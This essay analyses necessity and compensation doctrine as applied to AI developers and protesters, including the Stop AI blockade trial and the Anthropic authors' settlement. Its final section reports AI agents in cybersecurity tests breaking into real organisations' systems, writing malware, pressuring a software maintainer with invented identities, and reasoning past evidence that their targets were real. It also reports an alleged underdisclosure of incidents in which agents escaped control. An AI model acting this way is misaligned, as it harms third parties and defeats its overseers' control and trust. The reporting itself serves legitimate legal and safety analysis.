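The rule is hard on the person who loses the house. In *Dunbar v. Alcalde of San Francisco* (1850), a man sought compensation from the city for a building that the alcalde had ordered blown up during the same fire. He lost in the California Supreme Court, though referees had found that the flames would not inevitably have destroyed the building. The court recalled that outcome in *Correas v. City of San Francisco* (1851), another case about a demolished building. Dunbar's loss helped to protect the town, but neither the town nor his neighbours had to share it.

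Murray himself hoped the legislature would provide for compensation. In *Vincent*, O'Brien assumed that the public must pay when it takes private property out of necessity. Geary's lawyers borrowed a different solution from shipping. When a captain throws some cargo overboard to save a ship, the owners of the ship and the remaining cargo share the loss. The lawyers argued that if anybody had to pay Surocco, it should be the people whose buildings the explosion had saved. This seems fairer than leaving the whole loss with one owner, though it would be hard to work out who owed what in a burning city.

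### A German statute

Under section 904 of the German Civil Code, an owner may not stop someone from interfering with his property if the interference is necessary to avert a present danger and the threatened damage is disproportionately greater than the owner's loss. The owner can then claim compensation. This combines the results of *Ploof* and *Vincent*, and the section has no exception for public necessity. German lawyers have argued about whether the person who acted or the person he saved must pay, which the section does not specify.

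A different rule, section 228, applies when the property is itself the source of the danger. In a student exercise from TU Darmstadt's *Musterbeispiel Fallosung*, a dog attacks a man, who tears a slat from a nearby fence and kills the dog with it. The fence's owner can claim compensation under section 904, since his fence threatened nobody, but under section 228 the dog's owner gets nothing unless the man was to blame for the danger.

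Surocco's house was partly like the dog, because it would have passed the flames to its neighbours. A government that destroyed a dangerous AI system could also compare that system to the dog. But a man wrongly arrested because of software that pays for safety research is like the fence, because he did nothing to create the danger and somebody used him to fight it.

Austrian judges have more discretion. Under *§ 1306a ABGB* (JUSLINE), a judge decides whether someone who caused damage in an emergency must pay, and how much. The judge considers how the damage compares with the danger, whether the injured person held back from protecting himself out of concern for the person in danger, and how wealthy each of them is. A judge could therefore make a rich company pay in full for damage that a poor person might be excused from paying for.

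### Why anyone should pay for a permitted act

One explanation for the payment in *Vincent* is unjust enrichment, the principle that people should not keep gains they made at someone else's expense. Saarland University's *Bürgerliches Vermögensrecht* contrasts two starting points for such claims, one person's loss and another person's gain. On the gain-based view, the shipowner must pay because he kept his ship by using up part of someone else's dock. If the ship had sunk at the dock despite the ropes, he would have gained nothing and so owed nothing. This view fits the case imperfectly, since the judges based the sum on the damage to the dock rather than the much larger value of a steamship.

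For AI, unjust enrichment implies that a developer owes money when it profits from a harmful product, but perhaps nothing when the product loses money, even if it causes just as many wrongful arrests. If the product makes extinction less likely, everyone alive gains, so everyone should contribute, as Geary's lawyers suggested. In practice, that would mean a fund paid for by taxes.

Under corrective justice, a person who inflicts a loss on someone else should repair it, and many lawyers would add "if he was at fault", as Lewis did. The majority's result makes sense without fault because necessity permitted the shipowner to use the dock but did not make it his. He could not ask for the dock owner's consent in the storm, so he had to respect the dock owner's right by paying afterwards. On this view the developer, not the public, must compensate the arrested man for his full loss, whether or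 not the product made money or affected the danger.

A third explanation is that liability discourages people from doing more damage than they prevent. Suppose a captain can save a $300 boat only by doing $500 of damage to a dock. If he has to pay, he will let the boat go, which is the better result overall. Otherwise, he will damage the dock. Incentives also help to explain *Surocco*. Geary was protecting other people's property, so making him liable would have discouraged him from acting.

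An AI developer is partly in each position, because it keeps the income from its product while any reduction in the risk of catastrophe benefits everyone. If it had to pay for every injury, it might hold back a product that would do more good than harm, but if it paid for none, it could release a product that did nothing to reduce the danger and claim that it had helped. The second problem seems more likely, since the effect on catastrophe is harder to check than the income. A government convinced of the benefit could share the cost openly, and would then have to defend the evidence to taxpayers.

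### Shipowner or firefighter

The developer would prefer to be compared with Geary. It can argue that it is protecting the whole world and not just its own property, and Murray did not limit his rule to officials.

But Geary made nothing from the explosion. If he had carried off Surocco's stock before lighting the gunpowder and sold it, he might still have been right to destroy the house, but saving the town would not have entitled him to keep the money. A developer that earns income from a harmful product could pay the victims out of that income. If that left nothing for safety research, it would mean the victims had been funding the research.

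The evidence is different too. Everyone in San Francisco could see the fire, and the court had proof that it had burned past the site. Murray wrote that the necessity "must be clearly shown", and he trusted the rescuer's judgment over the owner's because the owner's was "clouded by interest". With AI, the developer's judgment is clouded, because it profits from the act it calls necessary. It therefore resembles the shipowner more than the firefighter. But unlike the shipowner, who did not cause the storm, the developer may have helped to create the danger.

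Someone who makes the expected-value argument has little reason to object to compensating the people harmed. At the regulators' figure of $10 million a life, a product that saves 80,000 lives in expectation is worth $800 billion. If it also causes a thousand wrongful arrests and each victim receives $100,000, the bill is $100 million, a tiny fraction of the supposed benefit. If the developer cannot raise the money, it can ask a government that accepts its figures to pay. If nobody accepts the figures, that is a good reason to doubt them.

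But paying does not make a harm permissible. The judges required the shipowner to pay after deciding that the crew were right to stay at the dock. Nobody had time to negotiate a price during the storm, so a jury set one later. A developer with months to plan can ask people for consent beforehand, and they can refuse or name their own price.

### What Anthropic paid for

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, is paying authors $1.5 billion, and the first payments arrived in November 2026. Three authors had sued in 2024 over its use of pirated books. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training Claude on books was fair use, which copyright law allows without permission or payment, but that keeping more than seven million pirated copies in a central library was infringement. The two sides then settled, and another judge gave final approval in July 2026. The money is therefore neither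 damages awarded after a trial nor compensation from a public scheme.

Anthropic's payment also differs from the one in *Vincent*, where the shipowner had to pay for something his crew were right to do. Anthropic agreed to pay over copying that a judge had found unlawful, though it won on the training itself. Sher Tremonte's *A $1.5 Billion Warning* (2026) treats this split between copying and training as the main lesson for other AI companies. Anthropic relied on fair use, so nobody had to decide whether preventing a catastrophe could justify the piracy. That argument would have been weak, because Anthropic could buy books lawfully and sometimes did.

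The settlement shows how the terms of payment affect who is compensated and by how much. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reproduces the novelist Courtney Milan's calculation that each claimed work would bring in about $3,127, usually split equally between author and publisher. Claimants came forward for 440,490 of the 482,460 works on the list. Many other authors got nothing because the settlement required a registered copyright and nobody had registered theirs.

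Tobias Wolff and other authors thought the settlement too low, turned it down, and are suing for up to $150,000 a work, according to Infobae's *Escritores de Stanford demandaron a Anthropic por usar sus libros pirateados* (2026). They also want a court to forbid Anthropic to train on their books, so they are asking for a right to refuse as well as more money. The Stanford law professor Paul Goldstein replied that licensing the millions of works used in training is impossible in practice. If he is right, paying afterwards may be the only realistic way to pay authors, but it also means that the company takes their work before the price is settled.

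It is doubtful that the $1.5 billion settlement will discourage other companies. Anthropic raised about $93.5 billion when it listed its shares, according to Infobae's *Anthropic inicia el pago de USD 1.500 millones a escritores* (2026), so the settlement was about 1.6 per cent of that. On the incentive theory, this does not prove that the sum was too small, because the right price depends on the harm and not on the company's wealth. But a company that expects to pay only when it is caught will expect to pay less than the harm it causes, even if each payment is fair.

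### What money cannot repair

Money compensates fairly well for damaged docks and pirated books. It compensates less well for a week in jail and the loss of a job and the neighbours' trust, though most people would rather have the money than not. It cannot compensate a person who is killed, though German law gives the family the cost of the funeral, the support they have lost and a sum for their grief. Even if Dudley and Stephens had supported Richard Parker's family for life, they would not have compensated Parker himself.

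This may be one reason why courts let people damage property in an emergency but not kill. Section 904 covers only things, and *Vincent* and *Surocco* concerned a dock, a house and some goods. None of these supports a general rule that a developer may injure people as long as it pays them.

Payment also depends on victims knowing they have a claim. The authors could search a list for their titles, but a woman whom faulty software rejects for a job may never learn why, and then she cannot sue. If most victims are like her, developers will pay for only a small part of the harm they cause and have too little incentive to avoid it.

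Nobody could sue over an AI catastrophe that killed everyone, so a developer that had to pay for every wrongful arrest would have a financial reason to reduce the arrests even if that increased the risk of catastrophe. People who worry most about catastrophe are right to object to this incentive. But excusing the developer from paying for the arrests would not make it more careful about extinction. Only rules that apply before a system is released, such as compulsory testing or licensing, could do that.

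## The blockade of OpenAI's offices: the necessity plea in the Kaufmyn trial

Compulsory testing or licensing would require legislation. Stop AI, a protest group in the San Francisco Bay Area, wants governments to go further and permanently ban the development of superintelligent AI. Its members have blocked the doors of AI companies to press for a ban. One member, the retired college teacher Wynd Kaufmyn, stood trial in 2026 and pleaded necessity, arguing that she had helped blockade an OpenAI office to prevent human extinction.

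### The chain on the door

On Saturday 22 February 2025, Stop AI members chained and locked the front door of OpenAI's San Francisco offices and sat down in front of it. Staff called the police. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business*, officers told the protesters that they were on private property and could carry on if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. They refused, and the officers cited them and cut the chain. Prosecutors charged Kaufmyn with four misdemeanours: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, unlawful assembly, and refusing to disperse at a riot.

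The group had prepared its defence before that day. Two other members were due in court on 6 January 2025 over blockades the previous autumn, and Stop AI announced on an events page that they would plead necessity "because OpenAI is building something that could kill everyone".

Kaufmyn's lawyer, Rose Mishaan, wanted evidence from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had once described the worst outcome of AI as "lights out for all of us". Altman was served with a subpoena on stage at a public event, as Levy (2025) reported in *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins*, but a judge quashed the subpoena in December 2025. The court had still not decided whether to allow the necessity defence when the trial opened the following year. In Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026), Kaufmyn guessed that the trial would last about ten days if the defence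 was allowed and would probably be shorter if it was not.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, testified for the defence about how hard it would be to guarantee that future AI systems were safe, according to IBTimes UK's *69-Year-Old AI Protester Jailed After Blocking OpenAI HQ*. In June 2026 the jury convicted Kaufmyn on all four counts. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* quotes Mishaan as saying that Judge Michael Begert then dismissed the charge of interfering with a business "because of first amendment issues", which would leave three convictions.

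Begert sentenced Kaufmyn to fourteen days in jail, reduced to seven by credits for time served. He also ordered her to stay at least twenty yards from OpenAI's headquarters and to pay fines and fees, which she could work off with 128 hours of community service. She surrendered on 14 August. Mishaan planned to challenge the stay-away order, but press reports of the sentence and the surrender mention no appeal against the conviction.

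### What the jurors may have been asked

David Krueger, an AI researcher whose charity has loose links with Stop AI, said that the jury had rejected Kaufmyn's necessity defence, according to a Guardian report repeated by NDTV. His statement implies that Judge Begert let the jurors consider the defence, but Krueger was speaking as a supporter. The press reports do not describe the judge's ruling or his instructions to the jury, and the District Attorney's announcement of the verdict does not use the word "necessity".

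Russell's appearance is better evidence that necessity was in play. Whether AI might kill everyone has no bearing on whether Kaufmyn sat in front of a locked door, so a judge would otherwise have had little reason to admit his testimony. But a judge can change his mind. In September 2014 five climate activists, known as the Delta 5, blockaded an oil train in Everett, Washington, and in January 2016 they became the first defendants in an American climate protest case whom a judge allowed to argue necessity. Common Dreams reports that Judge Anthony Howard let the jurors hear that evidence for most of the week, then told them to disregard it. He called the defendants "part of the solution" to climate change but said that precedent bound him. The jury convicted them of trespass and cleared them of obstructing the train, and some jurors reportedly hugged them afterwards.

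Russell's evidence might also have helped Kaufmyn's lawyers argue that she sincerely believed she had a necessity defence, even if Begert had ruled out the defence itself. On 30 April 2026, a few weeks before her verdict, the California Court of Appeal decided *People v. Hsiung* (2026), the case of Wayne Hsiung, an animal-rights activist who had entered poultry farms without permission. The court held that he had no necessity defence. But it also held that jurors should have heard about his sincere, mistaken belief that he had one, because such a belief could show that he lacked the specific intent that some offences require. One of those offences is trespass with intent to interfere with a business, and Kaufmyn faced the same charge under the same subsection.

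Begert probably put the necessity defence to the jury, but the published accounts do not confirm it. If he did not, the jurors were not asked to consider the danger of AI, and the verdict is not evidence of what they thought about it.

### Six things to prove

California has no choice-of-evils statute, so its judges developed the defence themselves. The Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 3403. Necessity* (2025) contains the standard wording for instructing jurors. Under it, Kaufmyn would have had to prove that:

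1. she acted in an emergency to prevent significant bodily harm or evil to herself or someone else;
2. she had no adequate legal alternative;
3. her acts did not create a greater danger than the one she avoided;
4. she actually believed that the act was necessary to prevent the harm;
5. a reasonable person would have believed this too; and
6. she did not substantially contribute to the emergency.

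She would have had to show that each of these was more likely true than not, a heavier burden than the Canadian smugglers in *Perka* had. A Californian defendant who convinces the jury on only five of the six still loses. Jurors do not have to explain their verdict, and Kaufmyn's might have had different doubts. One might have thought that Russell was exaggerating, while another believed him but doubted that a padlock would help.

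Kaufmyn was strongest on the last requirement, since she had no part in building AI. She would also have had little trouble showing that extinction is a significant harm, or that the blockade was less dangerous than what she feared. A chain on a front door could trap people in a fire, and the District Attorney said that the protesters had endangered public safety, but that risk is tiny compared with the death of eight billion people. Under the instruction, however, the comparison is between the danger a defendant creates and the danger she avoids, so if the blockade avoided nothing, even a small fire risk was the greater danger.

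The requirements about belief are harder to meet than they look. Kaufmyn was plainly sincere about extinction, and Russell's testimony would have helped her show that a reasonable person could share her fear. Altman's might have helped too, although a prosecutor could have answered that talk of danger also makes OpenAI's products sound powerful. But under the instruction, she also had to believe that the act was necessary to prevent the harm. Before the trial she told Gazetteer SF that she was "just focused on getting the message out", which she could have wanted without believing that a locked door would prevent extinction.

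The necessity plea was weakest on whether the defendants had a legal alternative and on the connection between the blockade and the harm it was meant to prevent. The emergency was also doubtful, and the judges who decided Hsiung's case had just made an emergency harder to prove.

### Planning an emergency

In November 2025 Kaufmyn told reporters that Stop AI saw "a credible risk of human extinction within the next one to three years", according to KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster. The notes to California's jury instruction on necessity describe the defence as covering harm in the immediate future, and a risk spread over three years hardly fits that description.

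The low probability of extinction is less of an obstacle to the necessity plea than the delay before it might happen. A defendant has to prove that there was an emergency, but not that the harm would probably have happened. Someone who breaks into a burning house because there is a one in five chance that a child is inside is clearly acting in an emergency. Geoffrey Hinton's highest estimate of the chance of extinction is also one in five, but over the next thirty years.

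Hsiung and several hundred others entered an egg farm in Sonoma County in May 2018, and activists from the same network entered a duck farm nearby a year later. They removed birds they believed were sick or injured. Before the first visit, a law professor had given Hsiung a written opinion that their actions were legally justified. The activists had also consulted a vet and trained in groups. According to the lawyer John M. Simpson in *California Court of Appeal Rejects “Necessity Defense” in Animal Rights Trespass Case*, they timed both visits to fall during or just before an animal-rights conference. The appeal judges thought that people who prepare so thoroughly cannot claim that an emergency left them no choice.

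Planning ahead does not seem to rule out an emergency. The surgeons who separated Jodie and Mary planned the operation for weeks, and a danger is no smaller because a rescuer brings the right equipment. Hsiung's supporters argue that cruelty is still an emergency when it happens every day. A Californian court took a similar view in 1998, when it held that a homeless man prosecuted for sleeping in a public park was entitled to have a jury consider necessity, although he had presumably lacked a bed for some time and could have predicted that he would need to sleep that night.

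Planning does show that there was time to try something lawful. The judges in Hsiung's case also made this point. California has a procedure through which anyone can complain of animal cruelty and obtain official action, and the judges found no evidence that he had used it, although he had complained to the sheriff and the district attorney without result.

The ruling would have bound Begert at trial. Stop AI had chosen a defence in January and arrived in February with a chain and a padlock, which looks much like Hsiung's preparation. If Begert nevertheless let the jurors consider necessity, he gave Kaufmyn more leeway than he had to.

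By July, both Hsiung and the state's Attorney General had asked the California Supreme Court to review the case (Roemer, 2026, *Can you trespass to save a chicken?*). The Attorney General's office objected to the part about mistaken belief, arguing that it makes "a defendant's own moral code a defense". The Sonoma County prosecutor welcomed the rest, saying in a statement quoted by KRCB, a local radio station, that no activist could now credibly claim to be mistaken about the law. Her point holds for future trespassers who have read the decision, but Kaufmyn acted fourteen months before the judges announced it.

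### When a lawful alternative counts

Kaufmyn had an obvious lawful alternative, which was to protest on the public pavement a few feet away. Whether it was adequate depends on the purpose of the blockade. If she wanted attention, a pavement protest would have drawn some, though less than her trial and week in jail did. If she wanted to stop OpenAI's work, a pavement protest would have failed, but the blockade also failed to stop it, and the police cut off her chain the same day.

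The leading federal case on protest, *United States v. Schoon* (1991), limits the necessity defence even more broadly. In December 1989 about thirty people went into a tax office in Tucson, Arizona, chanted against American spending in El Salvador and splashed fake blood on the walls and counters. Three of them appealed against their convictions, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states, held that they could not plead necessity. The judges distinguished direct civil disobedience, in which people break the law they object to, from indirect civil disobedience, in which they break some other law to draw attention to a policy. The Tucson protest was indirect because the protesters did not object to the rules about behaviour in tax offices, and the judges held that necessity is never available for indirect civil disobedience.

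They gave three reasons. A lawful government policy cannot count as a harm under the defence. An indirect protest is unlikely to prevent anything, because it depends on somebody else changing the policy. And a protester always has a legal alternative, since Congress may change its mind at any time, however unlikely that seems.

The last reason is the weakest. Most people would not call a legal alternative adequate if it had almost no chance of working. The same reasoning would also defeat a protester in any country with a parliament, whatever the parliament was allowing. Washington's Supreme Court took a more sensible view in 2021, when it allowed George Taylor, a pastor who had stood on a railway line to protest against coal and oil trains, to put necessity to a jury. The court held that an alternative must be effective to count as reasonable, and that a record of failed attempts is evidence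 that it was not effective.

Californian judges seem to take a position in between. According to Lexplug's *People v. Miceli*, a summary of a California appeal decision, a defendant was not entitled to the instruction because he had not shown that complaining to the police would have been futile. Another defendant might be able to show this.

In September 2024 California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required the largest AI developers to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Kaufmyn could have cited the veto as proof that the lawful route was closed. But seven months after the blockade, the same governor signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Its disclosure rules fall far short of the ban that Stop AI wants, but they show that the legislature was still working on the problem. The Act may also count against future protesters. In 2001 a Californian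 court refused the necessity defence to someone who had hoarded dozens of cats to save them from euthanasia, because state law allowed them to be put down. A prosecutor could similarly argue that the legislature has considered catastrophic AI risk and chosen to require disclosure rather than a halt.

Kaufmyn herself seems to think the lawful route matters. After her sentencing, she said Stop AI was turning its attention to the politicians in City Hall because "they're the ones that need to stop those companies".

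Nagle (2026) reports in *Just the Docs* that four non-profit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI in November 2026. They filed in the San Francisco Superior Court, where a jury had convicted Kaufmyn five months earlier. Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI* reports that the groups argue that developing systems which pose a catastrophic risk is a public nuisance, and want a judge to order the companies to stop. According to the headline of Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?*, lawyers doubt whether such cases can succeed.

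While the lawsuit is pending, it weakens a necessity plea, because it seeks exactly what the blockade was meant to achieve and injures nobody. If the lawsuit fails, the next protester's case would be a little stronger than Kaufmyn's on Taylor's reasoning, but no stronger on the reasoning in *Schoon*.

### Whether a locked door prevents anything

Federal courts treat a causal link as a separate element of the defence. California's jury instruction does not, but it still requires the act to be necessary to prevent the harm. The blockade comes closer to meeting that requirement than the protest in Tucson did. Splashing a tax office with fake blood could affect El Salvador only through Congress, whereas OpenAI's own staff were building the systems that Kaufmyn feared, so keeping them out of the building interfered with that work. No law required OpenAI to do the work, so the argument that a court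 cannot treat lawful government policy as a harm applies poorly to her case.

The blockade had very little effect. It took place on a Saturday, programmers can work from home, OpenAI's competitors were open as usual, and the blockade ended when the police arrived with cutting tools.

An expected-value calculation can make even this blockade seem well worth the harm it caused. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that AI will kill everyone, and that the blockade delayed this by one minute. Eight billion people would each have a 5 per cent chance of living an extra minute, which comes to about 760 years of life in expectation. That is an enormous gain from locking one door, so anyone who accepts the calculation should want many more such blockades.

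Nothing suggests that blocking access to one office for an hour delays a catastrophe by the minute the calculation assumes, or by any time at all. The lost hour might have gone into safety research, or a rival might have used it to get ahead. A blockade could also persuade some voters that people who worry about extinction are cranks. The calculation depends on whether the blockade delays or hastens a catastrophe, which nobody can measure. OpenAI could reach the same 760 years by supposing that its own work holds back a more reckless competitor for a minute.

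Mass protest is a better reply to the objection than arithmetic. If blockades led to a law, as sit-ins helped to do in the American civil rights movement, the causal link would be real even though it ran through other people's decisions. Krueger suggested that Kaufmyn might one day look like "the Rosa Parks of AI risk", and perhaps she will. But Parks was a direct protester in the sense used in *Schoon*, since she broke the segregation rule she objected to, and a court still convicted her. Her protest worked by changing the law, which is the kind of effect judges have refused to consider when a protester pleads necessity. They are probably right to refuse, because a jury can't decide whether a sit-in will persuade a legislature to act in the way it can decide whether a fire would have reached a house.

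### The same witness in Oakland

On 30 April 2026, the day of the Hsiung decision, a federal judge in Oakland kept the subject of extinction out of another trial involving OpenAI. Elon Musk, who had co-founded the company, was suing it for abandoning its promise to remain a non-profit, and his lawyers had hired Russell as an expert.

OpenAI asked the judge to exclude Stuart Russell. The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court* reports that OpenAI's lawyers called him a "prominent AI doomer" and his views speculative, although Altman had signed the same 2023 statement as Russell, which called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The trial concerned a charity's promises, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers let Russell testify, but not about extinction or catastrophe. According to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026),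 she accepted that AI carried risks and said that a federal court might one day hold a trial about them. ABC News' *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026) reports that Russell told the jurors about racial and gender discrimination, lost jobs, misinformation and chatbot users who had become psychotic.

In Oakland a judge admitted evidence of present AI harm and excluded evidence of AI catastrophe, while in San Francisco a jury heard from the same expert about future dangers. The difference came from what each trial had to decide, not from a ranking of the two kinds of harm. Gonzalez Rogers was deciding what would help jurors settle a dispute about a non-profit, and talk of everybody dying would have been more likely to distract them. In Kaufmyn's trial the danger was part of the defence, so if Begert had excluded it, he would in effect have decided the plea himself.

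Her ruling shows that a person who wants a jury to consider the danger of extinction needs a claim or defence that depends on it, and necessity is one of the few that do. The ruling cannot be cited as a finding that extinction is too speculative for a court.

When Musk's lawyer told Gonzalez Rogers that everyone could die because of AI, she pointed out that Musk was building a company in the same field. Any developer that pleads the danger of AI in court can expect a similar challenge to its credibility.

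### What a developer can learn from the verdict

Kaufmyn helped to lock a door, which inconvenienced a rich company for a few hours, and she gained nothing from it. If the danger of extinction did not excuse that, it may seem that it could hardly excuse a company for doing something worse, such as selling police software that it knows will put innocent people in jail.

A verdict binds only the parties and sets no precedent, so another jury could hear the same evidence and acquit. An acquittal of Kaufmyn would not have set a precedent either, or given Stop AI a right to chain doors, since California's judges describe the defence as a decision not to punish someone rather than as permission. The ruling in Hsiung's case carries more weight because trial judges must follow it unless the state's Supreme Court intervenes.

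The jury gave no reasons, which further limits what can be inferred from its verdict, but not as much as a developer might hope. Suppose the jurors did consider necessity. If they rejected it because they doubted the danger, that doubt also undermines the developer's argument, which depends on the same danger. If they thought there was no emergency, a company that releases products on a schedule has a weaker claim to one than the protesters did. If they thought Kaufmyn had lawful alternatives, so does the company, which can stop selling the product, ask the people affected for their consent, or ask a legislature for an exemption. The only likely reason that might help the developer is that the jurors thought her act could not reduce the danger, since a developer will say that its own work does.

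This is the more serious answer, and it is sometimes right. A company that finds a way to keep its AI systems under human control, and builds it into them, reduces a danger directly, which no protester outside the building can do. If the company had to break a rule to install the fix in time, it would have a better plea than Kaufmyn's, much like that of the engineers who break into a hospital's network to delete an escaped AI system.

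But the usual claim is less direct. The company says that selling a harmful product brings in money, the money keeps it ahead, its lead gives it influence over the industry, and its influence makes everyone safer. Each step after the first depends on what rivals, customers or governments decide to do. In *Schoon*'s terms, that is an indirect effect, and the chain is at least as long as the one from a sit-in to a new law. Russell's evidence also weakens the claim, because if nobody can guarantee that such systems will be safe, building them first may be no better than building them second.

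The developer also fails the requirement that Kaufmyn met most easily, which is that the defendant must not have substantially contributed to the emergency. A company that builds the world's most powerful AI systems has contributed to whatever emergency they pose. California's wording is stricter on this point than the Model Penal Code's. A jury might believe a small company that called its contribution insubstantial, but it would be unlikely to believe a leading one.

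The part of the Hsiung ruling about mistaken belief might be more useful to a company than it was to an activist. Hsiung had an opinion from a law professor, and a company can easily commission one from a large firm. If the ruling stands, an executive charged with an offence that requires a specific intent could tell the jury that his lawyers had advised him that the danger of AI justified the act. Simpson warns that an opinion written to reach the desired result will undermine a claim of good faith, but jurors may struggle to recognise such opinions. The argument would not help against charges that require no such intent, including most of those a company would face for injuring people through a careless release.

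Most developers will never have to make these arguments in a criminal court, because selling a harmful product is often legal. Kaufmyn faced a jury and went to jail when she lost. A company that makes the same argument about catastrophe in a blog post or a board meeting risks neither, so its claim deserves at least as much scrutiny as hers received.

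## Harm caused by AI safety work: evaluation breaches and the labelling of violent content

Companies and governments test new AI models for dangerous abilities before release. If a test shows that a model could help a criminal attack a hospital's computers, the developer can add safeguards or hold the model back. Testing therefore reduces danger more directly than selling a product to stay ahead of rivals does. But in 2026 several such tests led AI systems to attack strangers' computers. Another kind of safety work is reading violent and abusive text so that AI models can learn to filter it. This work harms the people who do it, and their employers can foresee the harm.

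No developer appears to have pleaded necessity for either harm, and no court has ruled on whether the defence covers these facts. Applying it here means reasoning from the cases and statutes.

### Tests that reached strangers

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks on a computer with little human direction. Testers measure an agent's hacking ability by telling it to break into a mock network and find a hidden piece of data. They often switch off the filters that block such behaviour in the public version, to see what the model can do without them.

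In July 2026 agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. About 700 agents took part over some two and a half days, according to a court complaint summarised in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face later concluded that they had been after the answers to the test. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), written before it knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible, reported that the intruder had reached some internal data sets and several service credentials. The company rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the credentials, hired outside investigators and told the authorities. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the intruder had also opened five customers' data sets, whose names suggested a link to hacking tests. OpenAI responded with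 more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and extra monitoring.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that in six of them, the earliest in April, models broke into the systems of three organisations. The worst of these intrusions exposed credentials and a database holding several hundred rows of an organisation's real data. In another, a model wrote malware that ran on fifteen real computers. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into the company's systems. The last intrusion affected one company's web application. Two of the three organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, and it was still trying to reach the other.

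Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day the review began. It also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. By 31 August, when it published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it had restarted the tests and most of the training with new controls, but some high-risk training was still waiting for review.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests the most capable models, found a similar problem on 28 July. In 10 of 122 runs, agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press its maintainer, who refused to accept it. The institute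 found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided because people were vigilant. It ended the runs within an hour of the alert. Later that day it cut off all its users' access to the models it had been testing, according to Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents*.

These harms were modest. Nobody was physically injured, and most of the harm was the cost of repairs and the exposure of data to unauthorized people.

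### Harm that nobody chose

Anthropic could not say that it entered three organisations' systems to avert a greater evil, because nobody at Anthropic knew that it had entered them. It is unlike the walker in the blizzard, who knows that she is breaking a door and can say why. Its position is much the same as that of the pharmacist in the Model Penal Code commentary, who has no defence because he did not know that he was averting anything.

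Some of what the agents did resembles the missing choice. Anthropic's older model, Opus 4.7, went on attacking after acknowledging in its reasoning that the target was real. Mythos 5 noted that its plan would be a genuine attack if it was on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it wasn't. A human employee who reasoned like that would be in trouble. But even if a court treated an agent's reasons as its owner's, they would not support a necessity plea, because the agents were trying to finish an exercise, not to avert an evil.

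A developer charged with a crime would do better to deny committing it than to plead necessity. The main American statute on hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires intent, and Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* points out that no human at OpenAI intended to hack Hugging Face. Schneier asks why prosecutors have not charged OpenAI, and how its case differs from the Morris worm, another experiment that got out of control. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program that spread across the early internet and crashed many of the computers it reached. He wanted to expose weak security and did not expect so much damage. A federal appeal court upheld his conviction in 1991, holding that prosecutors had to prove that he meant to enter the computers but not that he meant to harm them.

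That ruling answers Schneier's question fairly well. Morris intended his program to enter other people's machines, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic intended their agents to stay inside the test. Morris's good purpose did not save him from conviction, though, so his case is still a warning to anyone who breaks into a system for the sake of security.

A charge of recklessly causing damage, which is also an offence under the Act, is more promising. Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026) suggests that a company could face this charge if it deliberately disabled a model's safety features while leaving the model connected to the outside world. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* identifies a possible gap in British law, because its hacking law dates from 1990 and may not cover someone who recklessly or negligently releases a harmful system.

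The necessity defence would add almost nothing on a recklessness charge. Under the Model Penal Code, a person is reckless if he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, so jurors would have to decide whether the value of the test justified the risk before they could convict. If they thought it did, the developer would be innocent and would not need a defence. Otherwise, they would probably also find that the developer had been reckless in judging the test necessary, and the Code's own-fault limit would then remove the defence.

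A developer might instead say that it chose to run a test that carried some risk to outsiders, as an ambulance driver chooses to go through a red light at some risk to pedestrians. This is a fairer description of what happened, but the driver needs a defence because going through the light is itself an offence. Running a test is not an offence, so the developer has nothing to justify until somebody gets hurt, and by then the argument is about whether it was careless.

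### Fault and safer tests

Developers face the own-fault objection on two grounds, because they built the models whose dangers they need to measure and they set up the tests. The Model Penal Code might allow the defence despite the first, as it does for a man who burns one property to contain a fire he started. California's rule on contributing to the emergency would be harder to satisfy.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 for unfair business practices and creating a public nuisance. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that he called the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had chosen to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. His complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during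 testing, though it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Smalley's *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026) reports that the complaint also accuses the company of ignoring signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had got out.

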